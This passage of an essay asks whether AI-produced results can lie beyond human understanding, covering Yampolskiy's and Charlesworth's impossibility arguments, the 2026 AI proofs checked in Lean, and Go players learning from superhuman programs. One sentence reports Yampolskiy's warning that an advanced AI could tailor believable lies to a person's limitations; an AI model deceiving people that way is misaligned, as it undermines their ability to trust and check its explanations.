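Even if Davidson is right, he rules out only a complete failure of translation. A superhuman machine could talk to people about the weather, chess and medicine, which would be plenty of evidence that it meant something, and still have other ideas that nobody could translate. Davidson thought partial failures were also hard to interpret, because one can always attribute them to a difference of opinion instead of a difference in concepts. That makes partial failures hard to identify, but it doesn't rule them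 out.

David Manheim, who writes on AI risk, has asked whether the idea of achievements inaccessible to human minds is coherent. A superhuman chess program still plays chess, and people can follow much of what it does. But a superhuman composer might write music that sounded like static to people, and they might be unable to judge its quality. One answer is to test whether other programs can predict the next part of the "static" much better than chance, which would show that it had structure people could not hear. Manheim then gave up the example and narrowed his question to whether important fields contain solutions that a machine could reliably understand and people could not.

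The narrower question is coherent because we can describe evidence that would bear on it. Suppose a machine teaches other machines an idea that they then use to solve new problems, but people who study the same idea for decades, in every form anyone can devise, get no better at those problems. That would be far stronger evidence of closure than any comparison with monkeys, though it wouldn't be conclusive, because a better teacher might come along.

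### Yampolskiy's impossibility claims

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks mathematics can show that some machine decisions are beyond human understanding. His paper *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines two limits. Unexplainability means that certain decisions have no explanation that is both "100% accurate and comprehensible". Incomprehensibility means that, for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation.

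Both definitions rest on a trade-off between accuracy and comprehensibility. In Yampolskiy's example, a lender's neural network weighs a hundred facts about an applicant. If the explanation lists all hundred, along with the network's internal weights, the applicant learns nothing useful. If it lists only the top two, it leaves out 98 facts that contributed, and a decision based on those two alone might have gone the other way. One could convert the whole network into a huge tree of "if" statements, but Yampolskiy points out that people could read the tree but not understand it.

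He supports the trade-off with a counting argument about compression. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one. So no method can give every three-digit string its own shorter code, and the same is true at every length. If an explanation is a compressed copy of the data and the model behind a decision, some decisions have no explanation shorter than the data and model themselves.

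But an explanation doesn't have to be a copy. A doctor can explain why she prescribed penicillin without giving anyone the means to reconstruct her brain. An explanation can also be accurate without being complete. "Your debts are too high for this loan" is accurate if lower debts would have changed the decision, and the applicant learns from it what to change. Yampolskiy concludes that "a non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable", but the square of dots accurately explains why odd numbers add up to squares, and a child can follow it. He could call the dots trivial, but then "non-trivial" would mean little more than "hard to understand".

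It therefore makes more sense to ask how well someone can explain and use a result than whether they completely understand a fully accurate explanation of it. Few people could completely understand even a bicycle if the explanation had to cover every atom in the frame. Yampolskiy's concern about simplification is still reasonable, because whoever chooses which two of the hundred facts to include can mislead the applicant. He also warns that an advanced AI could tailor believable lies to a particular person's limitations.

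He also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that in any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, some true statements have no proof. If decisions correspond to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs, he reasons, some decisions have no explanation. But whenever a program reaches a decision, the record of its steps proves that it did so, though there may be no proof that the decision was correct. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list both of Yampolskiy's claims as not proven in their table of results, and note that the claims depend on treating an explanation as a proof.

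Yampolskiy's other arguments are about how clever a person can be. He predicts a barrier at concepts that would need an IQ above about 250, because nobody has ever scored so high. But IQ ranks people against one another, and on the usual scale a score of 250 is ten standard deviations above average. We would expect about one person in 10²³ to reach it, so no test could measure it, and nobody knows which ideas would require it. Yampolskiy also compares people with simple automata that cannot do what more powerful machines can. He grants that people with infinite time would belong to the same class as those machines, so this is a practical limit that Deutsch could accept.

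### Charlesworth's theorem

Yampolskiy finds further support in a theorem by the computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth about halting problems. Solving a halting problem means determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever, which can be very hard even for short programs. For example, a program of fewer than two dozen lines can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it finds one, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to show that it never stops.

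Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, considers an agent, human or machine, that studies a program for answering halting problems. Roughly, if the agent can correctly deduce what the program gets right and wrong, then the agent can also deduce that the program lacks the agent's own ability to solve halting problems. The reasoning goes like this:

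1. From any such program, S, one can build another program, T, that defeats it. If S answers that T stops, T runs for ever. If S answers that T runs for ever, T stops. If S gives no answer, T runs for ever.
2. S therefore never gives the right answer about T.
3. An agent who can deduce how S behaves can work out the right answer. If S answers, the truth is the opposite. If S gives no answer, T runs for ever.
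4. The agent has solved a problem that S cannot solve.

It follows that nobody can make all these deductions about a program that solves every halting problem they can solve. This applies whether the program matches the person or surpasses them, so it limits what people can know about superhuman machines.

The limit is also narrow, because the agent has to prove, for each of infinitely many programs, whether S gets it wrong. Someone who could explain all but one of S's answers would still fail. Charlesworth removed the word "understand" from this version of the theorem to make it clearer. He draws a conclusion about self-understanding by adding the computer scientist Donald Knuth's assumption that people don't really understand something until they can teach it to a computer.

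*Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (Charlesworth, 2019) presents a related theorem that applies to any agent. Either no computer program can accurately simulate the agent, or the agent cannot correctly answer a particular halting problem. Gödel's theorem would apply to human thought only if people reasoned infallibly and solely by formal rules, and Charlesworth cites experiments that contradict both assumptions. His theorem requires neither. It covers individuals, groups of people, and even objects such as rocks, which answer no questions. The theorem identifies only one specific halting problem for each agent, and another agent may be able to answer it.

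Yampolskiy takes the earlier theorem to suggest that a system that doesn't comprehend itself could not explain itself. But explaining one decision requires far less self-knowledge than the theorem rules out. A chess player, for example, can explain why she sacrificed her queen without knowing how her brain works.

### A billion steps

Practical limits can put an explanation beyond human understanding even if no theorem does. Suppose a machine explains a result in a billion steps, and a person reads one step a second. Reading them all would take about 32 years without sleep, or 95 years at eight hours a day. A thousand people working eight hours a day could split the steps and finish in five weeks, but each would have read only a thousandth of the explanation, and nobody would have understood the whole. People already face a mild version of this problem with very long formal proofs.

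The explanation is easier to follow if its steps fall into patterns. Suppose it uses only 1,000 routines, each 1,000 steps long, a million times in total. A reader can learn each routine once and then treat it as a single step, as people do with long division. Suppose also that those million uses fall into ten larger ideas, each made of 1,000 routines, and that the explanation applies these ideas 1,000 times in total.

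| How the reader takes the explanation | Steps to read | Time at one a second |
|---|---|---|
| Every step separately | 1,000,000,000 | 32 years |
| Learn the 1,000 routines, then read the million uses | 2,000,000 | 23 days |
| Learn the routines and the ten larger ideas, then read the 1,000 uses | 1,011,000 | 12 days |

Learning a routine takes longer than reading it, so the real times would be longer. Even if learning took a hundred times as long as reading, the reader would need a little over three years in the last case, about as long as a university degree. She would also learn ten ideas that she could use elsewhere and that the person who read every step might never notice. One of DragonGod's allies described general intelligence similarly, as the ability to pack complicated structures into compact abstractions and then solve problems with them.

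Some explanations may have no such patterns. By the counting argument, fewer than one in 500 strings of binary digits can be shortened by ten digits or more, so most possible strings have almost no pattern. The results that people and machines look for are not random strings, but a few may be close to random. Chess databases built by exhaustive search contain forced wins that last more than 500 moves, and people have found no general principle behind many of those moves. If there is none, the machine has no deeper explanation to give. It can go through the steps faster than a person can, but it too can justify each move only by the result of the search.

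It is hard to know whether a long explanation could be shortened. A theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which Brcic and Yampolskiy include in their survey, implies that any given set of axioms can prove only a limited amount about how incompressible strings are. For a long enough explanation, people may never be able to prove that no shorter one exists. A result that seems to require a billion unrelated steps may have a shorter explanation that no one has found yet.

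The harder case is an idea that has a pattern but whose parts make sense only when someone considers them all together. Yampolskiy puts human short-term memory at about seven items and imagines a machine that could hold a trillion. A person can write the other items down but still can't think about them all at once. If no one could break such an idea into smaller ones, the machine might understand it and people might not, even with unlimited time. The obstacle would be the current size of human memory. In the LessWrong dispute, one participant suggested that brain-computer interfaces might enlarge working memory, in which case perhaps only people with the implant could understand the idea.

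## What do the AI proofs of 2026 show about checking without understanding?

Mathematicians were arguing about checking without understanding long before AI. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. A computer then confirmed, case by case, that none of these arrangements could appear in a smallest counterexample, so no counterexample exists. This check was far too long for anyone to do by hand.

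In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that nobody could survey Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four-color theorem, meaning read it from beginning to end and confirm each step. He thought that anyone who accepted the theorem was relying on something like a laboratory experiment, and that mathematicians would have to change what they meant by "proof". Georges Gonthier completed a formal verification in 2005, and MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* uses the 29-year gap to show how far such checks used to lag behind research. After Gonthier's work, people no longer had to trust Appel and Haken's own code, but they still couldn't survey the proof.

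In a 1994 essay, the Fields medallist William Thurston attributed the controversy over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem to a wish to understand the proof as well as to know that the theorem was true. He thought doubt had little to do with it. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Benjamin Collas, 2026) quotes the essay's description of mathematicians' work: "What we are producing is human understanding." If Thurston was right, even a perfect check of the four-colour theorem would leave mathematicians wanting to understand the proof, and the same goes for the much larger results that AI systems produced in 2026.

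### What a proof assistant checks

A written proof leaves out most of its steps, and trained readers have to fill them in. Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, point out that this is far from the textbook definition of a proof. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author has to supply every step in a formal language. A small part of the program, the kernel, then checks whether each step follows from earlier ones and a few axioms.

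The result is hard to read. Leslie Ann Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, compares it to directions that tell a walker to lift the left foot, move it six inches and avoid the pebble, so that the walker would arrive without learning the way.

Formal proofs also used to be very slow to write. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, cites a 2005 estimate by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that formalizing one textbook page took about a week. AI agents have since made this far quicker. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that a company's agents turned the roughly 7,654 pages of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. At a week per page, that would have taken one person about 147 years.

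Lean's kernel can have bugs, so programmers have written versions of it in several languages. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. An author can also cheat, because Lean lets users add their own axioms, even false ones, or skip a proof with a placeholder. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells users to list the axioms that a proof depends on and accept only the three standard ones.

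No kernel can confirm that a formal statement means what its author intended. The same guide warns that it is very easy to write a complicated statement and call it the Riemann hypothesis when it is something else.

The slip can be as small as misreading a minus sign. Suppose someone claims in Lean that the sum of 2i − 1 for every i from 0 to n is n². In ordinary arithmetic the claim is false, because i = 0 contributes −1 and the total is n² − 1. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean treats 0 − 1 as 0, which makes the claim true, and the kernel would accept a proof of it. A reader who took the minus sign to mean ordinary subtraction would wrongly conclude that Lean had verified the formula for ordinary arithmetic.

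The usual protection is to have experts read the statement. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, includes statements of several famous problems that its maintainers have compared with the originals. Such checking is manageable because even a theorem with a very long proof usually has a short statement. A person can therefore have good reason to believe a theorem after reading only a tiny part of the code, as long as that part includes the statement and the definitions it uses.

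### A counterexample anyone can check

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which Goldberg dates to 1884. The conjecture concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. For example, one rule turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and another of the same kind undoes it by turning (u, v) into (u − v², v).

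The Jacobian determinant, a quantity from calculus, measures how much such a rule stretches or shrinks the space around each point. For the rule above, it equals 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a second rule of the same kind can undo the first. A counterexample is a rule that has such a determinant but that no second rule of the same kind can undo. One way to prove that it can't be undone is to find two different inputs with the same output, and a good student can do the algebra.

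Goldberg describes the Jacobian counterexample as a few lines long and says that anyone can check it, but that "it doesn't really teach us anything". The four-colour proof was too long to read, whereas people can hold this whole counterexample in their heads and still not see why it exists.

An older case makes the complaint clearer. Leonhard Euler conjectured that no fifth power is the sum of fewer than five others. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found this with a computer:

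27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224, so Euler was wrong. The sum doesn't show why these numbers work or where to look for others. In 1988, Noam Elkies disproved Euler's matching claim about fourth powers. His counterexample has numbers of up to eight digits and is more tedious to check, but he found it with a method based on elliptic curves that produces infinitely many more. Anyone who learns the method knows something about why the claim about fourth powers fails.

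No one has yet produced an equivalent of Elkies's work for the Jacobian counterexample. Collas compares a disproof to pruning a branch that grew in the wrong direction, since the cut doesn't show anyone where to look next. But he also notes that mathematicians soon began asking what they could learn from the counterexample about the original statement. Goldberg's verdict is therefore a little harsh. The counterexample gives mathematicians something to study as well as a reason to stop looking for a proof.

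### A verified theorem and a paper that doesn't match it

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down after a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that it can, with a written proof and a Lean formalisation. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), about ten thousand AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and formalising and checking it took another 17. The proof covers fluids pushed by a smooth outside force, although most people who talk about the problem mean a fluid with no such force.

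The manuscript runs to 166 pages. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, NPR asked mathematicians what they had learned from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper "is not written for humans". He could not tell from it which parts were important, which were routine, or how one idea led to another. Still, he thought mathematicians agreed the result was correct, because the Lean code had compiled.

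Gómez-Serrano's complaints are mostly about bad writing, and he expected the proof to help the field after "some serious re-writing". Mathematicians also had plenty of related work to compare it with. Quanta Magazine reports that by 2023 Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had proved, without relying on computers, that the related Euler equations can break down under a rough kind of outside force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on Navier–Stokes with Alpöge, called OpenAI's manuscript "a terribly written paper". He admitted that his own preliminary results, which he had rushed out with a lot of help from AI, were not well written either, but said their introduction at least had the key ideas.

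A less obvious problem came to light in October. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, compared the paper with the Lean code and found that the code is not a faithful translation. In several places, including Lemma 8.6, the code puts stronger conditions on the functions than the paper does.

Suppose, for example, that a paper states a lemma for all even numbers, but the Lean version proves it only for multiples of four, the only case the Lean proof needs. The final theorem is still proved, but nobody has checked the paper's claim about numbers such as 6 and 10. Someone who reads the paper to learn why the theorem holds may be studying a different argument from the one Lean checked, and it could contain a mistake.

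Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, a machine has checked one proof and people can try to read the other. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, complained that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

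On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, but it got little attention because of something else Alpöge announced that day.

### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model, though Mehta later gave the number as 719 and Understanding AI as 706. One manuscript contained a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem. The conjecture is about which features of a geometric shape come from smaller shapes inside it that polynomial equations can describe, and the special case covers one family of shapes, abelian varieties with complex multiplication. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many of the manuscripts and warned that the others could contain errors.

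Goldberg responded within a day, putting the number of major problems at 372, and stopped editing her essay so that she could take them in. She predicted that the results would turn out to be true, but said it was still unclear whether the manuscripts contained any proofs that people could read and learn from. No expert could have said much more so soon, and no single expert could ever assess all the results, because they range across combinatorics, probability, theoretical computer science and other fields.

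Three more results followed on 26 October. OpenAI published its model's output for two of them but held back the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of subatomic particles. According to the Hindustan Times article, a committee of five physicists was to decide what to do with the proof and wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it.

The committee later released the Lean code but not the 1,147 pages. OpenAI had described the result as part of the Millennium Prize problem on Yang–Mills theory. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit objected that the code proved less than that. He argued that OpenAI had proved only that a series of approximations has some limit, which can often be done without proving that the limit behaves as it should. Under the official description of the problem, such a proof doesn't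 count as the existence part unless its author also establishes the right properties by other means.

Woit is a fierce critic of the company's publicity, but readers can check his objection against the official wording. The objection concerns whether the theorem is the one people wanted, not whether the proof is valid, so both sides could accept every line of the code and still disagree. Woit added that within hours of the release other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations from the code, so he saw no point in keeping the original explanation secret.

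### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, says that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. If that is right, the prime numbers stray very little from their average frequency. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved it, along with a broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The only paper he released was a four-page note. The proof itself was written in Lean and filled 175,187 files and about 17 million lines (Michael Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

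Reading the whole proof at one line every ten seconds, without stopping to think about any of it, would take about 47,000 hours. At eight hours a day with no days off, that is a little over 16 years.

Checking the proof by machine took about a day. By 21 November Rubinstein had compiled every file, confirmed that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and run the proof through two independently written kernels without an error. Andrew Sutherland of MIT and others also ran their own checks. The Lean and Mathlib communities then issued a joint statement, which ITHome's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints in full. They said they had "full confidence" in the proof and that it proved exactly Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had vetted. They also said that two of the checking programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false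 proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

This is about as thorough as checking gets, and it closed most of the gaps left by the Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills cases. There was no paper that the code could fail to match, and nobody had to argue over the statement. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human yet understood it.

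Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He had combined two ideas in a simplified setting and steered Claude towards the full problem, but Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end. He said that he had little mastery of one of the main subjects, and that his timeline partly paraphrased an AI summary which "might make zero sense".

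His note also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Several outlets repeated the figure as fact, including MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). He later said it was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He wrote of the code, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and suggested that much of it might turn out to be unnecessary.

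He was soon proved right. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted two much shorter Lean proofs of the same five theorems. By the next day, the more compact proof had passed all of Rubinstein's checks.

| Lean proof | Lines | Reading time at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | about 17,000,000 | 16 years |
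| Readable edition, 25 November | about 300,000 | 104 days |
| Compact edition, 25 November | about 76,000 | 26 days |

The time needed to read the proof had fallen from sixteen years to a month in five days, so most of the original length came from a hasty write-up and not from the theorem. The table also shows that a shorter proof isn't always easier to understand. The edition for readers is four times as long as the compact one, presumably because readers need material that a kernel doesn't. Even someone who could keep up the pace for 26 days shouldn't expect to understand the compact edition by the end.

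### What people have learned from the Riemann proof

Within two weeks mathematicians could describe the overall plan of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three stages, which go roughly like this:

1. Certain weighted sums over prime numbers stay below a fixed limit throughout some very long ranges.
2. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of Riemann's line, one of these sums would have to break the limit somewhere in such a range. There is therefore no zero to the right.
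3. A known symmetry pairs every zero on the left of the line with one on the right. There is therefore no zero on the left either, and the important zeros all lie on the line.

Specialists already understood the methods behind the second and third stages. The difficulty lies in the first. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of that stage's central ideas as a conflict between how divisible certain objects are and how large they can be. In a simple version, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 must be 0. Number theorists often use this kind of argument in proofs.

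In the Riemann proof, the divisibility comes from a chain of constructions called theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetrical function into another. Alpöge was astonished by the length of the chain Claude proposed, which was about the square root of the size of the sum. For the primes up to a million, that is about a thousand lifts. He expected this one line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He had not thought of it, but he could see at once why it was remarkable.

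Accounts of the whole proof are less complete than their titles suggest. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen numbered hypotheses. It proves none of these outright and relies on the Lean code for the rest. In *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, Olga Holtz (2026) gives a short derivation from a similar sum over primes and says that she does not derive the arithmetic bound it needs. Her six pages leave out roughly the same part of the proof as Rubinstein's 265, although MeteoWeb presented them as the long-awaited translation of the proof into human terms.

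Root.cz mentions two longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, both written largely by AI. It says that people had not yet independently reviewed either one in full. After Navier–Stokes, readers have good reason to want such a review, because a written account can be fluent and close to the code but still differ from it at the step that matters.

Root.cz also reports that on 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to a wider class of functions. The new code compiles but assumes three outside theorems, and someone still has to confirm that it states them correctly. Being able to adapt an argument to new conditions is a good sign of understanding, but here it is hard to tell whether the people at Axiom understood the method well enough to adapt it or their AI agents did most of the adapting.

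The Clay Mathematics Institute will consider awarding a prize only if mathematicians generally accept the result and at least two years have passed since its publication in a suitable outlet. Understanding AI reports that a rival proof is also under review, in a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If Masullo's proof is correct, mathematicians will be able to compare a proof written by a person with one mostly found by a machine.

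### Who should do the explaining?

Few of the mathematicians who objected to these results thought they were wrong. On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published the letter *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, complaining that AI companies and mathematicians had different goals. Maynard, a signatory, told NPR that solving Navier–Stokes had never been only about the answer, and that "it was about the human understanding behind it". Goldberg welcomed the letter but pointed out that it offered no solution.

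Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, separates the work into generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. AI has made the first two much easier, so the third now limits progress. Goldberg reports that Tao thinks mathematicians were wrong to use open problems as a proxy for understanding. While only people could solve hard problems, anyone who solved one had usually learned something worth teaching, so rewarding the solution did little harm. A machine can solve one without anyone learning anything. Goldberg mostly agrees, although she doubts that mathematicians ever thought carefully enough about understanding to choose a proxy for it.

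In a March interview quoted by Understanding AI, Tao said that mathematicians prized problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution would probably need new mathematics or an unexpected connection. The proof appears to contain such a connection, since it links the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, expected a proof to complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, but he was talking about a proof that was both correct and understood.

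Collas draws the sharpest distinction between proof and understanding. He argues that the product of mathematics is understanding, which each reader has to rebuild, and that theorems and proofs are only a residue. Machines can make theorems and proofs almost free, but the expensive work of reading, repairing and teaching them then falls on academics, whom nobody pays for it directly. He calls this an externality, an economic term for a cost that one party's activity imposes on others.

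The term fits up to a point. Pollution is the textbook externality, but mathematicians can ignore a manuscript in a way that a factory's neighbours cannot ignore its smoke. They will mostly choose to explain results that interest them. An unexplained manuscript may still spoil a problem for a student who was halfway through solving it.

Collas and Goldberg disagree about what companies should provide with AI proofs. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems with Lean certificates. In line with the Leiden Declaration, a set of principles on AI and mathematics from June 2026, it did not claim that people were the authors. Collas approved of all this but objected that the manuscript named no one a puzzled reader could write to. Goldberg thinks companies should simply post their statements and certificates, and that mathematicians don't need coddling. Buzzard's complaint is closer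 to Collas's view.

If a company's own explanation is as bad as mathematicians found the Navier–Stokes paper to be, readers might do better to start from the code, as several groups did with Yang–Mills. But a good explanation from the people who ran the system could save others months. Sernau's shorter proof, for example, came from inside Anthropic, and outsiders were using it within a day.

### Is this just the usual delay?

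First proofs are often ugly, and later mathematicians usually tidy them up. Alpöge expected "short arguments to follow fairly quickly", and the first two weeks mostly support his prediction. The proof is now more than 99% shorter, and people have worked out its plan and at least one of its main ideas. No one has yet read and confirmed an account of the hardest part, but referees often take longer than two weeks just to start reading a paper.

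People can also struggle to understand their own proofs, and formalising a proof can help. In 2019 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, finished a proof so complicated that he wasn't sure it was right. He told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he didn't think he could rebuild it in his head. He asked the Lean community for help, and a group of volunteers spent months formalising the central part. Their code confirmed that part, and Scholze wrote afterwards that the work had also taught him why the argument worked. To write each step down, the volunteers had needed to ask why it was true. AI agents can now write the formal version in hours, which saves a great deal of labour but removes one of the ways people used to learn from a proof.

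The four-colour theorem is the main evidence on the other side. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas cut the list of arrangements to 633, but they still needed a computer. Fifty years after Appel and Haken's proof, nobody has published an accepted proof that a person could check by hand. People understand the strategy well and could teach it in an afternoon, but they don't know why all 633 cases work out, and there may be no reason beyond the cases themselves.

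The Riemann proof looks more promising than that. Its difficult stage rests on theories that number theorists have developed for decades, rather than on a long list of unrelated cases. Someone may find a method behind the Jacobian counterexample, as Elkies did for fourth powers, or it may remain an isolated fact.

The Riemann proof is also a poor guide to how the other results will fare, because it is the most famous. Dozens of people compiled it on the first day, and several groups were soon writing guides. Mathematicians have to divide their remaining attention among the 722 October manuscripts. If explaining each one properly took two specialists two months, the whole set would take about 240 person-years. Thousands of mathematicians could finish that within a year if they shared the work evenly, but each manuscript may have only a handful of suitable readers, who have their own work to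 do. Another release of the same size could arrive before they finished.

Goldberg worries about where those readers will come from. PhD students learn by solving problems that are hard but not too hard, and she thinks AI may soon solve almost any problem a student could finish in four years. She expects this to last for about twenty years, and says that many young people are already leaving mathematics, though she gives no figures. If she is right, the delay could become permanent because too few people would know enough to read the proofs, rather than because of the limits of the human mind.

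She suggests that departments give more weight to how well candidates explain mathematics, and that journals focus more on exposition and leave programs such as Lean to check correctness. Students could also train by explaining machine proofs. A student who replaced even a few of Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses with proofs that people could follow would learn a great deal of number theory, and the work would make a good thesis if her department were willing to count it.

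## Have people learned new ideas from machines that surpass them?

Mathematicians have had only months to study the AI proofs of 2026, but Go and chess players have spent years learning from programs that beat them. Their games are recorded move by move, so researchers can measure how much the players have improved and test what they have learned.

### Go before and after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of it than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) quotes Lee's reaction to the match: "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more."

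Shin and colleagues tested whether professional Go players had learned anything by scoring more than 5.8 million of their moves from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each position, they compared the chance of winning after the human's move with the chance after the move preferred by KataGo, a later superhuman program, using KataGo's estimates for both. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance and the human's gave 52%, the human's move lost three points and scored 97 out of 100.

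Average scores hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo won its matches and other superhuman programs came out. Scientific American notes that the improvement may still not be enough for people to beat the programs consistently.

Shin and colleagues also measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before. If the first nine moves had occurred in some earlier game but the tenth had never followed them, the tenth was the novel move. Novel moves should come later as the database grows, and for decades they did, but after AlphaGo they began to come earlier.

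Shin and colleagues also estimated how the quality of these moves changed. The table gives average scores relative to ordinary moves before AlphaGo, adjusted for the player and the stage of the game.

| | Before superhuman AI | After superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| First novel move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Before AlphaGo, a Go player who departed from known sequences of moves typically lost about 0.6 points more than on an ordinary move. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.1 points. Gains of this size are small for a single move, but they can add up because each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves.

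### Did the players understand the new moves?

Shin and colleagues found evidence that Go players did more than memorise the machines' moves. When they excluded the 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, they found that the quality of the rest had risen too. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, although 99% of opening sequences were new by move 21, so players could not have memorised the right reply to the whole position. It rose too for replies to an opponent who had just departed from the machine's preferred line.

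To test novelty in the same way, they added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs and dated them just before AlphaGo's victory, so that copying one of those sequences would no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty barely changed.

These tests make it unlikely that players were only reciting machine games, but players may still have copied shorter sequences. Go players learn stock sequences for the corners of the board, and a position that is new as a whole can include a corner that both players have studied with a program. Choosing a corner sequence that suits the rest of the board takes judgement, but the game record doesn't show whether the player could explain why it works.

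Players can also study more than a program's moves. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Go, reports that observing an AI's reasoning processes seems to improve people's decisions. Go programs typically display a few candidate moves, each with a chance of winning and an expected continuation, but players have to work out the reasons themselves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that models can now justify their actions in English. That could save players much of this work if the justifications are right.

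The timing makes AI by far the most likely cause of the improvement, but Shin and colleagues say they haven't established how AI led to it. Professionals may have improved by playing new moves, or they may have improved by reviewing their mistakes with a program and become more adventurous at the same time.

The game became less important to some players even as play improved. Lee retired in 2019, partly because, he said, even if he became the best player in the world, there would be an opponent nobody could defeat.

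### How to take a concept out of AlphaZero

Go professionals had to infer a program's ideas from its play. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside a program for ideas that people don't have and tried to teach them to people. AlphaZero, also from DeepMind, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) showed that it had still learned many human concepts.

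AlphaZero's neural network converts each position into thousands of numbers, and a search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights on those numbers. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results then shows how strongly the concept is present. They found the weights in three steps:

1. They picked positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would expect to score about 61% against the weaker. Anything it knew that the weaker one didn't, it had learned late in training.
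2. In each position, they took the continuation AlphaZero chose and some inferior ones it had considered.
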